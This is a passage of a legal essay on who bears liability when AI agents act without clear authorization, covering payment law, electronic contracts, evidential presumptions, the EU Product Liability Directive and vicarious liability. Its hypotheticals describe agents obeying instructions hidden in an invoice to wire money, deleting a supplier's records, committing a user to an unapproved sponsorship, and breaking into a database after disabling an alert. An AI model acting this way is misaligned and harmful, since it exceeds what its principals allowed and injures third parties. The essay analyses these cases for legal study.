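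The customer bears the whole loss, however, if they acted fraudulently or were grossly negligent in protecting their credentials. A bank would probably argue that giving a password to an AI agent was grossly negligent. The gross negligence test is still more flexible than the American exclusion, because a court can consider how the customer chose the agent and what safeguards it had.

PSD2 also covers licensed companies that initiate payments for customers. If such a payment was unauthorized, the bank first refunds the customer, and the company must then compensate the bank if the company was responsible. An AI company with this kind of license could therefore have to pay for its own agent's mistakes without the customer having to sue it.

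A new Payment Services Regulation will replace PSD2's rules. The Council of the EU published the agreed text on April 23, 2026 (Dudkowiak, *PSD3 and PSR*, 2026). According to the law firm Freshfields, the regulation keeps the duty to refund unauthorized payments but lets banks defer a refund for up to 15 business days if they have objective grounds. It also adds new liability for fraud. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and Finologee expected official publication in the second half of 2026. PSD2's rules will therefore govern disputes over agents' payments until at least the spring of 2028.

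### Business transfers and the security procedure

Businesses in the United States get much less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs their wire transfers. A customer who authorized a payment order has to pay it, but under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, an order can also bind the customer "whether or not authorized".

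The bank must first prove that it accepted the order in good faith and followed a security procedure the customer had agreed to, such as requiring a code from a registered device. The procedure must also be commercially reasonable. If the bank can't meet these conditions and the customer didn't authorize the order, the bank bears the loss.

If the bank does meet them, the customer can still avoid the loss by proving that the order wasn't caused by anyone it had entrusted with payments, or by anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained the codes from a source it controlled. *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, as reproduced by Public.Law, applies this test regardless of "whether the customer was at fault". If neither side can find out how the thief got in, the customer pays.

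Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice and wires $200,000 to a stranger. The agent enters the right code, so the order passes the bank's security procedure. The company would then have to show that the stranger didn't get in through the company's systems, which is close to impossible when its own agent sent the order. The company could have protected itself with a written instruction to the bank, for example to pay only listed suppliers, because the bank must generally respect such limits.

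### Contracts made by electronic agents

Every state except New York has adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without an individual's review. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew about it.

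Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. In an example from the official comments, a business uses a computer programmed to order goods when stock falls within certain limits. The order is the business's act, and the comments say the rule prevents anyone from ascribing it to the machine.

A seller who wants to enforce the order still has to prove that it came from the buyer or the buyer's program, so this isn't quite a presumption. The seller can use any evidence, including evidence that a security procedure works, but if it can't prove this, it has no contract to enforce. The buyer can defeat the claim by showing that a stranger sent the order. Once the seller proves that the order came from the buyer's program, the buyer can't avoid it merely because no human saw it.

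The drafters assumed that electronic agents would act within preset programming. In their comments, they also recognized that artificial intelligence might produce autonomous agents, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the Act applies to today's purchasing agents.

Under the Act's rule on mistakes, someone who types 100 instead of 10 while dealing with a store's program can sometimes cancel the order, if the program gave them no chance to correct the mistake. The rule covers a mistake by an individual, so it doesn't clearly help a buyer whose own agent orders 100 instead of 10.

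### Credentials given on purpose

All these schemes work best when the parties dispute whether someone had access. With AI agents, access is usually undisputed, because someone gave the agent a login to do its job. The parties instead disagree about whether that permission covered a particular act. Giving an agent credentials therefore weakens the usual defenses.

| Scheme | Who bears the loss if nobody can prove who had permission | What changes when the agent received the credentials on purpose |
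|---|---|---|
| Car owners, New York | The owner, if the driver was negligent | The owner's best defense, theft, is seldom available |
| Consumer transfers, US | The bank | The customer may bear the whole loss until they notify the bank |
| Consumer transfers, EU | The bank | The customer may bear the whole loss if a court finds gross negligence |
| Business transfers, US | The customer, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure | The customer can rarely show that the access came from elsewhere |
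| Electronic contracts, US | The party trying to enforce the contract | The buyer can't object that no person reviewed the order |

Better evidence could prevent some of these disputes. FBT Gibbons describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographic signatures to tie a purchase to the limits the consumer set. If a shopper has signed for running shoes under $150 and the agent buys a television, the parties can compare the purchase with the signed limits. The signatures can also counter planted text meant to change the order on its way to the seller. They record only what someone agreed to buy, though, so they are little help when an agent deletes a file.

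### The presumption applied to the erased records

In the erased-records case, suppose the purchasing agent used a login that the supplier had created for the deployer. A presumption against whoever supplied the credentials should fall on the deployer, because it chose to give the login to an agent, while the supplier only opened an account for a customer. If the agent broke in without a login, or found one that nobody had given it, the presumption wouldn't apply.

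The result depends on exactly what the court presumes. If it presumes that the deployer itself ordered the deletion, the deployer can rebut the presumption, because the surviving evidence makes such an order only 30% likely. The supplier then still bears the million-dollar loss.

The supplier does better if the court presumes that the order came from the deployer or from someone the deployer allowed to use the agent. This is closer to the law on cars, where the owner is liable for anyone who has permission to drive. The evidence makes it 70% likely that the user or the deployer asked for the deletion, so the deployer cannot rebut the presumption. It pays the million and can then try to recover it from the user.

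Suppose investigators find a hidden instruction in an invoice, which makes it 60% likely that an outsider caused the deletion. If this counts as a defense, as the theft of a car does, the supplier bears the loss. Under a rule modeled on Article 4A, the deployer would still pay, because the outsider got in through an agent that the deployer controlled. The Article 4A model seems better for planted text, since the supplier had no control over what the agent read. But proof that the instruction came from the supplier's compromised system should relieve the deployer of liability.

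The obvious objection is that the presumption penalizes innocent holders of credentials. In 100 cases with the original evidence, the deployer always pays, although it gave the order in only 30, and in another 30 neither it nor the user did. An innocent deployer may have lost its log in a fire, and it's hard to prove that nobody gave an instruction.

But without any presumption the supplier bears the loss in all 100 cases, and it never authorized anything. Somebody innocent will often pay under either rule. The case for choosing the deployer is that it could have requested a login without deletion rights and kept a better log. (A court might still reduce the supplier's compensation for letting a customer's account delete records.)

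The objection is much stronger when the holder is an individual. Shoppers who use Perplexity's assistant on Amazon supply their own accounts, so the presumption would fall on them rather than on the company that built the assistant. Other AI companies could escape it by having customers enter their own passwords. The New York attorney's suggestion that AI providers should pay avoids this problem.

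A cap like the one on stolen bank cards would protect the individual, but banking law can cap the customer's loss because the bank bears the rest, and no bank does so when an agent deletes a file. If the user had provided the login in the erased-records case and the law capped the user's share at $500, the supplier would still bear the other $999,500 unless another rule made the deployer or developer pay.

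## Presumptions of defect, fault and causation

A court that can't establish who authorized an agent's act can still help the victim by presuming something else the victim would otherwise have to prove, such as that the developer's product was defective, that the deployer was careless, or that someone's carelessness caused the harm. These presumptions usually fall on businesses, so they are less unfair than presumptions against an individual who let an agent use their login. How much they help the victim depends on how easily the defendant can rebut them.

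### How a presumption ends

American law divides the burden of proof into the burden of production, which is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the judge or jury. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production. Lawyers call this a "bursting bubble" presumption because it disappears once the defendant produces evidence that a reasonable jury could believe. California's presumption in res ipsa loquitur cases works the same way. Other presumptions also shift the burden of persuasion, so the defendant loses unless it convinces the jury.

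*St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks*, a 1993 U.S. Supreme Court case, shows how little it can take to end a presumption. Melvin Hicks had proved enough for the law to presume that his employer discriminated against him. The employer gave other reasons for firing him, and the trial judge didn't believe them. The Supreme Court held that offering those reasons had ended the presumption anyway, so Hicks still had to prove that race was the motive.

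Suppose the court in the erased-records case presumes that the deployer was careless. A manager testifies that staff reviewed the agent's permissions every quarter, but has no documents to support this. If the presumption shifts only the burden of production, the testimony is enough to end the presumption, and the supplier then needs other evidence of carelessness, which it may not have. If the presumption shifts the burden of persuasion, the supplier wins when the jury disbelieves the manager or can't decide.

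Most lawsuits over AI agents will probably arise under state law, and in those cases federal courts follow the state's rule on what a presumption does. In California, some presumptions shift only the burden of producing evidence, while others shift the burden of persuasion. A new federal statute saying only that courts "shall presume" carelessness would normally fall under Rule 301, which shifts only the burden of producing evidence, so it might do little for victims. To shift the burden of persuasion as well, Congress would have to say so in the statute.

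### Two hunters and one pellet

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of persuasion to the defendants on causation alone. Charles Summers was hunting quail with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson. Both Tice and Simonson fired at a bird that flew up between them and Summers, and a pellet hit Summers in the eye. They had the same kind of gun and ammunition, so nobody could tell whose pellet it was. Each was 50% likely to have fired it, just short of what Summers had to prove. The court held both men liable unless one of them could show that the pellet wasn't his.

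The trial judge had already found both hunters negligent, because each had fired toward a man he could see. Without that finding, the court would have had no good reason to shift the burden. If Simonson had fired carefully, he would have owed Summers nothing even if the pellet was his, so making him prove whose pellet it was could have forced him to pay when he was not at fault. The ordinary claim against Tice would also have failed, because it was only 50% likely that Tice had fired the pellet.

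The Restatement (Third) of Torts keeps this condition. The victim has to sue everyone who might have caused the harm, prove that each of them acted wrongfully and exposed the victim to the risk, and prove that at least one of them caused it. (Some courts later went further with market-share liability, which divides a loss among manufacturers according to their sales.)

The supplier in the erased-records case might use *Summers* by proving that the developer released a model it knew would ignore limits, and that the deployer gave a purchasing agent deletion rights it didn't need. Each company would then have to show that its own lapse wasn't the cause. But the supplier first has to prove both lapses, and a user who set a routine task probably wasn't careless. In *Summers*, the pellet had to come from one of two guns, whereas an agent might have deleted the records even if both companies had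 been careful. *Summers* therefore helps a victim who knows what each company did wrong but can't tell which mistake caused the harm.

### What the Product Liability Directive presumes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, goes further. It counts software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Older agents stay under the previous directive, from 1985. But according to the explanatory recitals in the Council of the EU's published text, a substantial modification makes software a new product from the date of the modification, even if the change comes from an update or the system's own learning.

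The victim must prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless or authorized the act. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

"Manufacturer" includes a business that sells someone else's product under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) therefore predicts that companies that sell agents under their own brand will be liable. If the fault lies in a model that the seller built into the agent, the model's developer can be liable too, and the victim can collect the full amount from either company.

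Under Article 9, once a victim has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, and the recitals include documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose. For an agent, that might mean a readable timeline of its commands. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Belgium's government acknowledged that these duties go beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

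Article 10 then sets out when the court must presume a defect or causation. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the victim establishes | What the court presumes | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | A developer withholds test results despite a court order |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The agent lacks a logging function that the law requires |
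| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect | An agent deletes the family photos it was supposed to sort |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | An agent that confuses folders has emptied the wrong one |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the missing element is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain why the model deleted the files |

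The last row matters most for AI agents. The recitals name machine learning as a kind of complexity that can make proof excessively difficult. The victim has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove that or explain how the AI system works. The victim must still show that a defect or the causal link is likely.

The recitals contrast this with the usual standard in national law, which "often calls for a high degree of probability". The presumption should therefore help most in countries with a demanding standard. It may change little in Ireland, where a victim ordinarily has to show only that something is more likely than not. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed looser wording than "excessive difficulties", although the directive doesn't expressly let countries vary this condition.

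The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but Article 10 doesn't specify how strong the rebuttal evidence must be. A developer might show that a failing disk destroyed the files, or that the agent correctly carried out a clear instruction from the user. It also has separate defenses that it must prove, including that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Developers will probably rely on this defense when a model does something that no test had revealed. The directive lets countries withhold it in some circumstances, however, and Finland will continue to do so.

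Two other provisions limit a developer's defenses. A developer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release if the cause was software still under its control. It also can't pay less because a third party contributed to the damage, for example by exploiting a security weakness. If an agent is defective because strangers can too easily take it over with planted text, the developer owes the victim the full amount even though a stranger wrote the text.

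### Who can claim, and for what

None of this helps the supplier in the erased-records case if it is a company, because only natural persons (human beings) can claim under the directive. However, an insurer that has compensated a person can take over that person's claim.

A supplier who trades as an individual wouldn't do much better. The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data only if the data "are not used for professional purposes". If an agent wipes a freelance photographer's computer, the photographer can claim for the family pictures but not for the clients' pictures. The directive excludes physical property only if the owner uses it exclusively for work, so it covers a laptop used for both work and personal purposes, but apparently not a client list stored on it.

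Purely financial losses also fall outside the directive. ActuIA points out that the seller of an agent is liable for harm to people but not for lost money, so a customer whose agent pays the wrong person would need another legal basis for a claim. The directive does cover financial losses that result from the types of damage it lists, such as the cost of recovering the family pictures.

The supplier can still sue under national negligence law, but it can't rely on the directive's presumptions. Even individuals may have to wait for those presumptions in some countries. Member states had to put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and Reed Smith found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Individuals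 generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so the old rules may still apply in countries that are late.

### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The supplier could have gained more from the European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which covered any type of victim and any type of damage. It dealt with claims based on fault, such as negligence, and would have made two parts of them easier to prove.

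Under the first presumption, which EU Monitor reproduces, if a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was supposed to prove. The barrister McCormick suggested in *New EU liability rules on AI* (2022) that a defendant could rebut the presumption by proving a different cause. Victims could have asked for an order before suing, and against companies they weren't suing. But these orders would have been available only for systems that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, classifies as high-risk, which probably excludes a routine purchasing agent.

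The proposal would also have helped victims prove causation. Once a victim established a relevant breach, the court would have presumed that it led to the AI system's output, if this was reasonably likely. In one of the Commission's examples, which fits agents well, a company breaches a duty to limit where a system operates, and the damage occurs outside those limits. The court could then consider it reasonably likely that the breach influenced the output.

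In the erased-records case, if the supplier proved that the deployer had a duty to confine the agent to the ordering system and failed to do so, the court could presume that this failure led to the deletion. Because the agent probably isn't high-risk, the supplier would also have to convince the court that causation was otherwise excessively difficult to prove. The presumption would not normally have applied to a private user who simply started an agent for its intended purpose.

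The Commission deliberately left the burden of proving fault with the victim. It described rebuttable presumptions as the least interventionist tool and feared that reversing the burden would hamper innovation. Businesses had warned against a complete reversal when the Commission consulted them.

The Commission withdrew even this modest version. It announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme and completed it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. In between, Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. In December 2025, the legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

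Some members of Parliament want to replace the withdrawn directive. In a debate on October 22, 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants AI companies to be held responsible for harm, just as the manufacturer of an exploding phone charger would be. She also wants the law to cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap there, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it didn't place the product on the market or put it into service.

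Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, described the same concern in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. He said several members of Parliament think neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments.

Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the Commission partly by blaming reluctance among national governments. He also said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, objected to more regulation and said that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, countered that its fines can punish a company without compensating the victim,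 and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation.

Benifei's criticism is persuasive when the victim is a business, since the supplier can't claim under the Product Liability Directive and would receive nothing from a fine. But bringing back the 2022 text wouldn't give van Sparrentak what she wants, because it required fault, whereas a phone manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. The supplier would still have to identify the careless step. A study Parliament published in July 2025 went further than either idea and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

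### A presumption that the AI malfunctioned

In *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, the business law scholars Hiller and Sewell (2025) propose that American judges, without waiting for legislation, presume that an AI system malfunctioned if it is advanced, opaque, and used to make consequential decisions affecting individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption.

Hiller and Sewell defend the presumption on the grounds that the companies are best placed to explain their systems and shouldn't benefit from opacity that they designed. They add that the Supreme Court has long used presumptions to assign burdens of proof, for reasons such as probability, fairness and efficiency. But precedent could also weaken the proposal. If courts gave this presumption the same effect as the one in *Hicks*, a vendor could end it even with an explanation that the judge didn't believe.

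Their main example is discrimination. They use the presumption of malfunction to build a further presumption of disparate impact. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, even if it looks neutral. They then apply both presumptions to a lawsuit over AI in employment.

The idea suits hiring systems better than AI agents. A hiring system makes similar decisions about thousands of people, so a vendor could answer with statistics on who was rejected. Nobody can compile such statistics about a single deletion. The erased-records case may also fail the third condition, since the victim is a business and the agent wasn't making a decision about an individual. Even if the court presumed a malfunction, a supplier suing in negligence would still have to show that someone was careless.

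In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan offers a way around that last problem. Courts would bring product liability's malfunction doctrine into negligence law and extend the duty of care to economic injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Deliberately erasing another company's records would be a serious wrong, so the supplier would have a good argument that the extended duty covers its loss.

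### When courts hold missing records against a party

Adverse inferences like the one the tribunal drew against Air Canada in *Moffatt* have a long history. In the English case *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce the stones at trial, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless he did.

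Modern American courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve information it should have kept for a current or reasonably foreseeable lawsuit, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to offset the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss. But the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavorable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them.

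So the remedy for the gap in the deployer's log depends on why the entries are missing. If the deployer deleted them after the supplier complained, in order to hide them, the court can presume that they would have hurt the deployer's case. If an employee carelessly let the system overwrite them after the complaint, the court can order only lesser remedies. If they disappeared in routine deletion before anyone could foresee a dispute, or the deployer never recorded those steps, the supplier has no remedy under Rule 37(e).

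Some state courts have been tougher on businesses with a duty to keep records. In *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (1987), a patient sued a Florida hospital over an operation for which the surgeon's report was missing. The Florida Supreme Court held that if the report was missing because of the hospital's negligence, and the patient couldn't prove her case without it, the hospital would have to prove that the operation had been done carefully. This shifts the burden of persuasion to the hospital, and the patient doesn't have to show that anyone concealed the report on purpose.

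*Valcin* would be a good model for AI agents if deployers had a comparable duty to keep logs. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) proposes making logging part of the standard of care for agents, and treats the log as the main evidence of where an agent departed from its authorized task. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A complete log would show whether the agent had asked him to approve the sponsorship.

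However, the supplier couldn't win an ordinary negligence claim just by showing that the deployer breached a duty to keep logs. Even if a careful deployer would have kept a log, its absence didn't cause the agent to erase the supplier's records. The breach helps the supplier only if the court also shifts the burden of proof, as in *Valcin*. Shifting the burden would give deployers a stronger reason to keep logs.

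The Product Liability Directive has a similar gap. A defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, which doesn't include a log that has been destroyed. The victim can rely on missing records if the law required the product to have a logging function and it didn't have one. Otherwise, the victim has to use the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult.

### Strict liability under another name

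The main objection to these presumptions is that some defendants can never rebut them. CLM, an association for insurance claims and litigation professionals, describes a hypothetical lawsuit over a self-driving car that runs a red light. The manufacturer's engineers can reconstruct what the car did but not why its neural network did it. If a defendant can rebut a presumption of carelessness only by explaining the neural network's decision, every defendant loses, however careful it was. The presumption then works as strict liability, even if the legislature or court believed it was keeping a fault requirement.

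The objection also applies to the Product Liability Directive, although liability under it never depended on carelessness. A manufacturer is supposed to pay only for harm caused by defective products. If courts presume both the defect and causation, a manufacturer that can't explain what happened may have to pay even though its product was not defective.

A defendant usually doesn't need to explain why the model chose a particular command. A deployer can instead show which permissions the agent had, which acts needed approval and how it tested the system. This evidence works well against a presumption of carelessness but less well against a presumption of defect, because a careful manufacturer can still sell a defective product.

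Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on how many careful defendants can prove that they were careful. Suppose that 100 deployers' agents have each erased a supplier's records, and that 53 of the deployers were careless and 47 careful, as in the first Bayes calculation. Under strict liability, all 100 pay. Now suppose the court presumes carelessness and shifts the burden of persuasion, and that no careless deployer rebuts the presumption. If 80% of the careful deployers can prove their care, about 62 deployers pay. If only 20% can, about 91 pay. If none can, all 100 pay, just as under strict liability.

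A legislature could keep a presumption from becoming strict liability by specifying in advance what evidence is enough to rebut it, such as dated permission records and independent tests on tasks like the ones the agent performs. Careful deployers would then know what to keep. If even they couldn't produce such evidence, a presumption would reach the same result as strict liability but cost more, because the parties would still pay lawyers and experts to argue about rebuttal.

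## Vicarious liability: answering for an agent as for an employee

When a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, the delivery company has to pay, even if it chose the driver well, trained them properly and maintained the van. This is vicarious liability, the liability of one party for a wrong done by another. Lawyers also call it respondeat superior, Latin for "let the superior answer". Good records might help the company rebut a presumption that it was careless, but they are no defense to vicarious liability.

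The cyclist doesn't have to prove that the company authorized the dangerous driving either. In the English case *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the driver of a horse-drawn bus pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and damaged it. The company had given its drivers written instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because the driver had been doing its business, however badly. If such instructions were enough to avoid liability, any employer could avoid it by issuing them.

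A similar rule for AI agents would help the supplier in the erased-records case, because the supplier wouldn't have to find out whose instruction, if any, led to the deletion. It would instead have to show that the deletion was a wrong, that it was part of the agent's work, and that somebody counts as the agent's employer. All three points are open to dispute when the agent is software, though they are usually simple when the employee is a van driver.

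### Which acts belong to the job

American courts have traditionally looked at what the employee was trying to do. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, an employer isn't liable for what an employee does during a separate activity that the employee doesn't intend to benefit the employer in any way. So a clerk who deletes the wrong folder while making room for new invoices is acting within the scope of employment, but one who deletes it to punish a former lover is not.

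Many of the older cases involve journeys. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English judge, Baron Parke, said that a master isn't liable for a servant who was "going on a frolic of his own". An employer is still liable if a driver makes a minor detour, such as leaving the route to buy a sandwich, but not if the driver takes the van to the coast for the weekend.

*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) fits neither idea well. A Coast Guard ship was in a floating drydock for repairs when a sailor named Lane came back drunk from shore leave. For no apparent reason, he turned some wheels on the drydock wall, which opened valves that flooded the tanks on one side. The ship slid off its blocks and damaged the dock.

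Henry Friendly, the appeals judge who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that Lane hadn't been trying to serve the Coast Guard, but held the government liable because a business can't fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents "characteristic of its activities". The crew had to cross the drydock to reach the ship, and it was foreseeable that some sailors would come back drunk. But Friendly thought the government should not have had to pay if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

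*Bushey* is the most promising of these tests for victims of AI agents, because a court can apply it without knowing what the agent was trying to achieve. But courts in many states still require that the employee meant to serve the employer, so victims can't count on *Bushey*.

British courts hold an employer liable for an employee's wrong if it was so closely connected with what the employee was authorized to do that they can fairly regard it as done in the ordinary course of employment. The UK Supreme Court found that this test was not met in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v. Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at Morrisons, had to send the company's payroll data to its external auditors. He resented an earlier disciplinary warning, so he kept a copy and put the details of nearly 100,000 employees on the internet.

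Thousands of those employees sued Morrisons and won in two lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Morrisons wasn't liable merely because Skelton's job gave him the opportunity to leak the data. He had been pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business. A court using *Bushey* might have decided against Morrisons, since a disgruntled insider is a familiar risk of keeping payroll records.

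Skelton's victims lost mainly because he acted on a grudge against his employer, and an AI agent will usually have no grudge against the company that runs it. But the deployer can still use the other half of the court's reasoning, and argue that the agent's account on the supplier's system only gave it the opportunity to delete the records, and that deleting them had nothing to do with buying goods.

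### Software has no duties to breach

If an employed van driver carelessly injures a cyclist, the driver is personally liable, and vicarious liability lets the cyclist claim against the employer too. Nobody can sue an AI agent, however. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that AI is property under current law, with no rights or duties, so it can't incur liability itself.

An AI agent's lack of legal personhood need not rule out vicarious liability, because the law has sometimes made people pay for the acts of someone it refused to recognize as a person. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of Roman slavery. Enslaved people could trade with a fund called a *peculium*, and the master was liable for their deals. The master owed the full amount if he had ordered the deal, but otherwise his liability could be limited to the value of the fund. A modern legislature could likewise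 make a company liable for software that can't be sued.

The *peculium* rules covered business deals, which can be binding even if nobody did anything wrong, but vicarious liability for an accident requires a wrong by the employee. If the cyclist swerved in front of a driver who was going slowly and paying attention, neither the driver nor the delivery company owes anything. An AI agent has no legal duty of care to breach, so on a strict reading it can't be negligent, and there is no wrong for an employer to answer for.

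The problem is just as serious for wrongs that depend on a state of mind. American hacking law is the clearest example.

### The intent gap in hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon invoked against Perplexity, applies to anyone who knowingly sends a command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. It also applies to anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorization and damages it, even if the damage is reckless or accidental.

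A prosecutor can infer intent from what a person did to break into a supplier's system, but when an AI agent breaks in without being told to, there may be no person who intended the entry. As Mukherjee and Chang put it, modern AI can perform the forbidden act but can't have the guilty mind. Victims can already sue for damages under the Act, but they have to prove a violation, so they also face the problem of showing intent.

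Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

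The gap mainly affects claims that depend on intent, because a company that was careless with its agent could still be liable in negligence. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that experts and lawmakers are debating whether to use the hacking statute, Federal Trade Commission rules or new federal laws against AI companies.

The Perplexity dispute didn't raise this problem, because people at the company had meant the shopping assistant to enter Amazon's store.

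### Who counts as the employer

Even if a court accepted that an agent had done something wrong, the court would still have to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user was the agent's employer. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open-source model hosted in the cloud. If the agent harms another company, it is unclear which of the companies involved should pay.

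Courts have dealt with a similar problem when one business lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbor authority hired out a crane and its driver, who negligently injured someone. The hirer told the driver which cargo to move, but the harbor authority controlled how he operated the crane. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the harbor authority liable, even though its contract with the hirer said the driver was the hirer's employee.

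A deployer could similarly argue that it only tells the agent what to buy, while the developer's training determines how the agent buys it. The developer would reply that the deployer wrote the agent's instructions and chose which tools it could use. Both control how the agent works, and such shared control is less common with crane drivers.

A court doesn't necessarily have to choose between them. In *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's assistant crawled through ducting at a factory and damaged a sprinkler system, which flooded the building. Two companies had been entitled to supervise him. The English Court of Appeal held both vicariously liable and had them share the cost equally.

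American law on borrowed workers varies by state, and the developer's position is particularly uncertain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

### Treating the agent as if it were a person

Several scholars would address the lack of a legal wrong by asking how the law would treat the same act by a human. Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) considers several analogies for AI, including products and animals, and concludes that the best is an agent working for a principal. The principal would then be strictly liable for the AI, much as an employer is for an employee. Ramakrishnan cites Lior as one of several scholars who would hold both users and developers liable when an AI system does something that would be wrongful if the system were a legal person.

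Treating an AI agent's act as if a human had committed it neatly supplies the wrong that vicarious liability requires, and legislatures have already used this approach for other purposes. California's S.B. 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. According to Ramakrishnan, its definition of these risks includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. New York's RAISE Act has a similar definition. These definitions determine which risks developers must plan for, but they don't settle whom developers must compensate.

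Courts would still need a way to decide what a system "intended". Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose the idea of functional intent, under which a court should look at how the system behaved without deciding whether it has a mind. If an agent tried three passwords, disabled an alert and then opened a locked database, its behavior would be good evidence that the entry was not accidental.

Mukherjee and Chang offer a more detailed version, which they call Operational Agency. It substitutes three observable features of a system for the mental states and standards that courts look for in people. The system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its prediction of consequences for foresight, and its safety architecture for care. A court would then draw a causal graph connecting the system's behavior to the choices of the developer, deployer, user and anyone who had retrained the model.

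In their example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for any copying and may not have been able to supervise the other agents. The graph is supposed to show which human choices made the copying likely.

Mukherjee and Chang present Operational Agency as a way to organize evidence for existing doctrines, including vicarious liability. It doesn't itself determine who pays, and they don't want to make AI a legal person. It is weak as a default rule because it relies on evidence of how the system operated, and if part of the log is missing, some of the graph will be guesswork.

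The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, has backed imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues for this approach. Developers would design agents to refuse illegal orders, as a good employee should. Agents could have these duties without having rights or money of their own.

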